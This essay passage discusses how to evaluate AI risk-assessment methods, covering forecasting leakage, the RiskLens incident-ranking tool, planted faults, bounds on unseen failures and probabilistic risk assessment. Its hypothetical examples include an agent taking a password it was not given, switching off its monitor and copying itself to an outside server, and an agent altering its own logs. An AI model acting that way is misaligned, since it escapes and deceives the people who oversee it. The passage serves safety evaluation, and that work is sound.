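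The choice of systems can also reveal the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. Likewise, if the organisers choose only systems that later had a serious incident, the teams can infer that something went wrong. The set should therefore include similar systems that had no known incident.

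The same problem is harder to control when analysts use language models, whose training data may include accounts of the incidents. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve this because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably identify when their information dates from.

A published training cutoff is also only a rough guide to what a model knows. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The model could have guessed, since the visit was already under discussion, but they recommend adding a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff or using the model's release date instead. Date-limited web searches can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to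 pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

A little leaked knowledge can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Suppose that, without leaked knowledge, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen. Its error would be $0.6^2$, or 0.36. If a faint memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to $0.3^2$, or 0.09.

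The usual check for memorised answers compares a model's performance on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' performance on earlier and later questions, using only questions whose answers emerged after the models' cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, although they could not have memorised any of the answers. This is because models know more about the world close to their cutoff. A drop in performance is therefore not proof that a model had seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate memorisation from this difference in knowledge, however many questions there are.

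One remedy for leakage is to also test an older model whose training ended before any of the incidents. Suppose the new model anticipates 70% of the incidents from before its training cutoff and 50% of those after it, while the old model anticipates 45% and 40% of the same two sets. The old model's 5-point drop cannot come from memory. If the new model would also have dropped 5 points without any memory of the incidents, the other 15 points of its 20-point drop are leakage, and its corrected score on the earlier incidents is 55%. That assumption may fail, for example if the old model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge. A prospective test avoids the problem if the organisers freeze the model and its search results on the cut-off date.

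### What RiskLens tested

Past incidents can also show what hazards a new product might pose. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built *RiskLens*, a tool that takes a description of an AI product and ranks past incidents by relevance. It contains 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a site that lists new products. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens picked out a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails.

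To build the ranking model, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each product and incident under eight headings, such as technology and field of use. GPT-4o also rated the relevance of 50,000 product-incident pairs, and the ranking model learned to predict those ratings. Tang and colleagues then compared the tool with a simpler one that ranks incidents by how similar their descriptions are to the product's. GPT-4o judged which tool's suggestion was more relevant, without being told which tool had made each one.

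| Comparison | RiskLens preferred |
|---|---|
| 50 products left out of training | 212 of 246 (86.2%) |
| 150 products from the following 20 months | 128 of 150 (85.3%) |
| After adding 13 headings based on users' comments | 224 of 245 (91.4%) |

GPT-4o supplied the training ratings and also judged the results, so RiskLens had in effect been trained to match its judge's relevance ratings. It is somewhat reassuring that one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.71. The rise to 91.4% is harder to interpret, because Tang and colleagues rewrote the judge's criteria using comments from the same 21 users who had inspired the new headings.

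By this standard, the ranking still worked for later products as the market changed and the share of products classed as autonomous agents rose from 1% to 18%. But Tang and colleagues did not check whether any of the products later caused the harms in the incidents that RiskLens suggested. The 85.3% therefore measures judged relevance and does not measure how often the warnings came true.

In the study by Tang and colleagues, the 21 users rated their own risk assessment plans higher on all 11 measures after using the tool. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no control group and that nobody else rated the plans. People who spend longer on a plan would probably think better of it even without the tool.

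RiskLens could enter the proposed trial as another method. For each new product, the organisers would register RiskLens's top five suggestions and five incidents drawn at random, then later check which set more closely resembled the product's own incidents.

### Harms that have never happened

The organisers can test parts of the task, but they can't directly test a method's ability to anticipate an unprecedented catastrophe. If the 100 incidents include no catastrophes, the methods' recall for catastrophes could be anything from 0% to 100%.

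Near misses and precursor events provide some evidence. A precursor completes some of the steps in a feared scenario. Suppose a team's list describes an agent that obtains a password it was not given, switches off its monitor and copies itself to an outside server. If a company's logs show an agent taking the first two steps after the list was written, the team deserves credit for predicting them. The last step remains untested and may be much harder. Many precursors never lead to serious harm, so a method that predicts precursors well may still be poor at identifying the dangerous ones.

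The organisers can also plant known faults in a copy of the system, such as a backup job that reports success without saving anything, and count how many each team finds. If a team finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its recall is 70%, although with so few faults the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Planted faults can include severe hazards that nobody would allow in a live system. An STPA specialist will tend to think of faults that STPA is good at finding, so people from several traditions should choose and plant the faults, and none of those people should analyse the system.

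Simulations go further because the organisers can let a scenario run. As in the nuclear simulator studies, teams predict what will happen, and the organisers then watch people and the agent deal with the scenario. Simulations can also reveal failures that no team listed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to decide when a developer has tested enough, building on an old idea for estimating how often a naturalist will meet a new species. If 60 failure types have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 60/1,000, or 6%. The paper's method gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops when it looks low enough.

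A test of the method used about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which a language model had helped to identify 538 types of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. Adequate assurance about a catastrophe would require a much lower limit. Even if no new failure appeared, a single check at the usual 95% confidence would need about 3 million sessions to show that the chance was below one in a million. The test tasks also have to resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, but a catastrophe may begin with a kind of task that nobody thought to include. The limit also ignores severity, so it can be low even when the one type of failure not yet seen is the worst.

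Experts can forecast intermediate steps whose outcomes will be known soon. For example, they could estimate the chance that within six months an agent will get past a particular type of monitor in a controlled test. The organisers score these forecasts when the date arrives, which gives the experts feedback they would never get from a forecast of the catastrophe itself. However, good forecasts of technical steps do not show that the experts can judge how governments or markets would react.

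Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a form of quantitative risk modelling that engineers use in nuclear power and aerospace, makes such steps easier to find. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for AI systems. The assessor works systematically through aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. For each hazard, the assessor traces a path from the system to harm in society, places the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

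An outsider can use these records to check an assessment before any catastrophe occurs. A second team can work through the same aspects, see which hazards the first team left out, and compare likelihood bands. It can also test individual assumptions. For example, if an estimate depends on the agent being unable to alter its own logs, the team can give a sandboxed agent the same permissions and a reason to try.

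Even if assessors agree on the bands, the bands may be wrong, and small errors can multiply along a path. Suppose an assessor gives three successive steps probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which multiply to 1 in 10,000. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is about 1 in 370. A sandbox might expose the error in the first step, which happens often enough to measure, but the later steps may involve whole companies or countries, which a sandbox can't easily reproduce.

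A method that identifies common harms well may still miss new or catastrophic ones. The checklist copied from last year's incidents might do very well in the trial because many incidents repeat earlier ones, but it could not include a harm that has never occurred. Common incidents also tend to involve only one or two failures, while a catastrophe may require several safeguards to fail together. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find and exploit ways to fail that its designers did not anticipate, so past failures may be a poor guide to what a more capable system will do.

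Evaluators can look for signs of this by scoring minor incidents, serious incidents and planted catastrophes separately, and by reporting how each method does on harms unlike any in the databases at the cut-off date. If STPA leads on familiar, minor incidents but falls behind on more severe or less familiar ones, its overall recall is no reason to choose it for assessing catastrophes. If it leads throughout, that is some reason to expect it to keep its lead on harms slightly more severe or less familiar than those tested.
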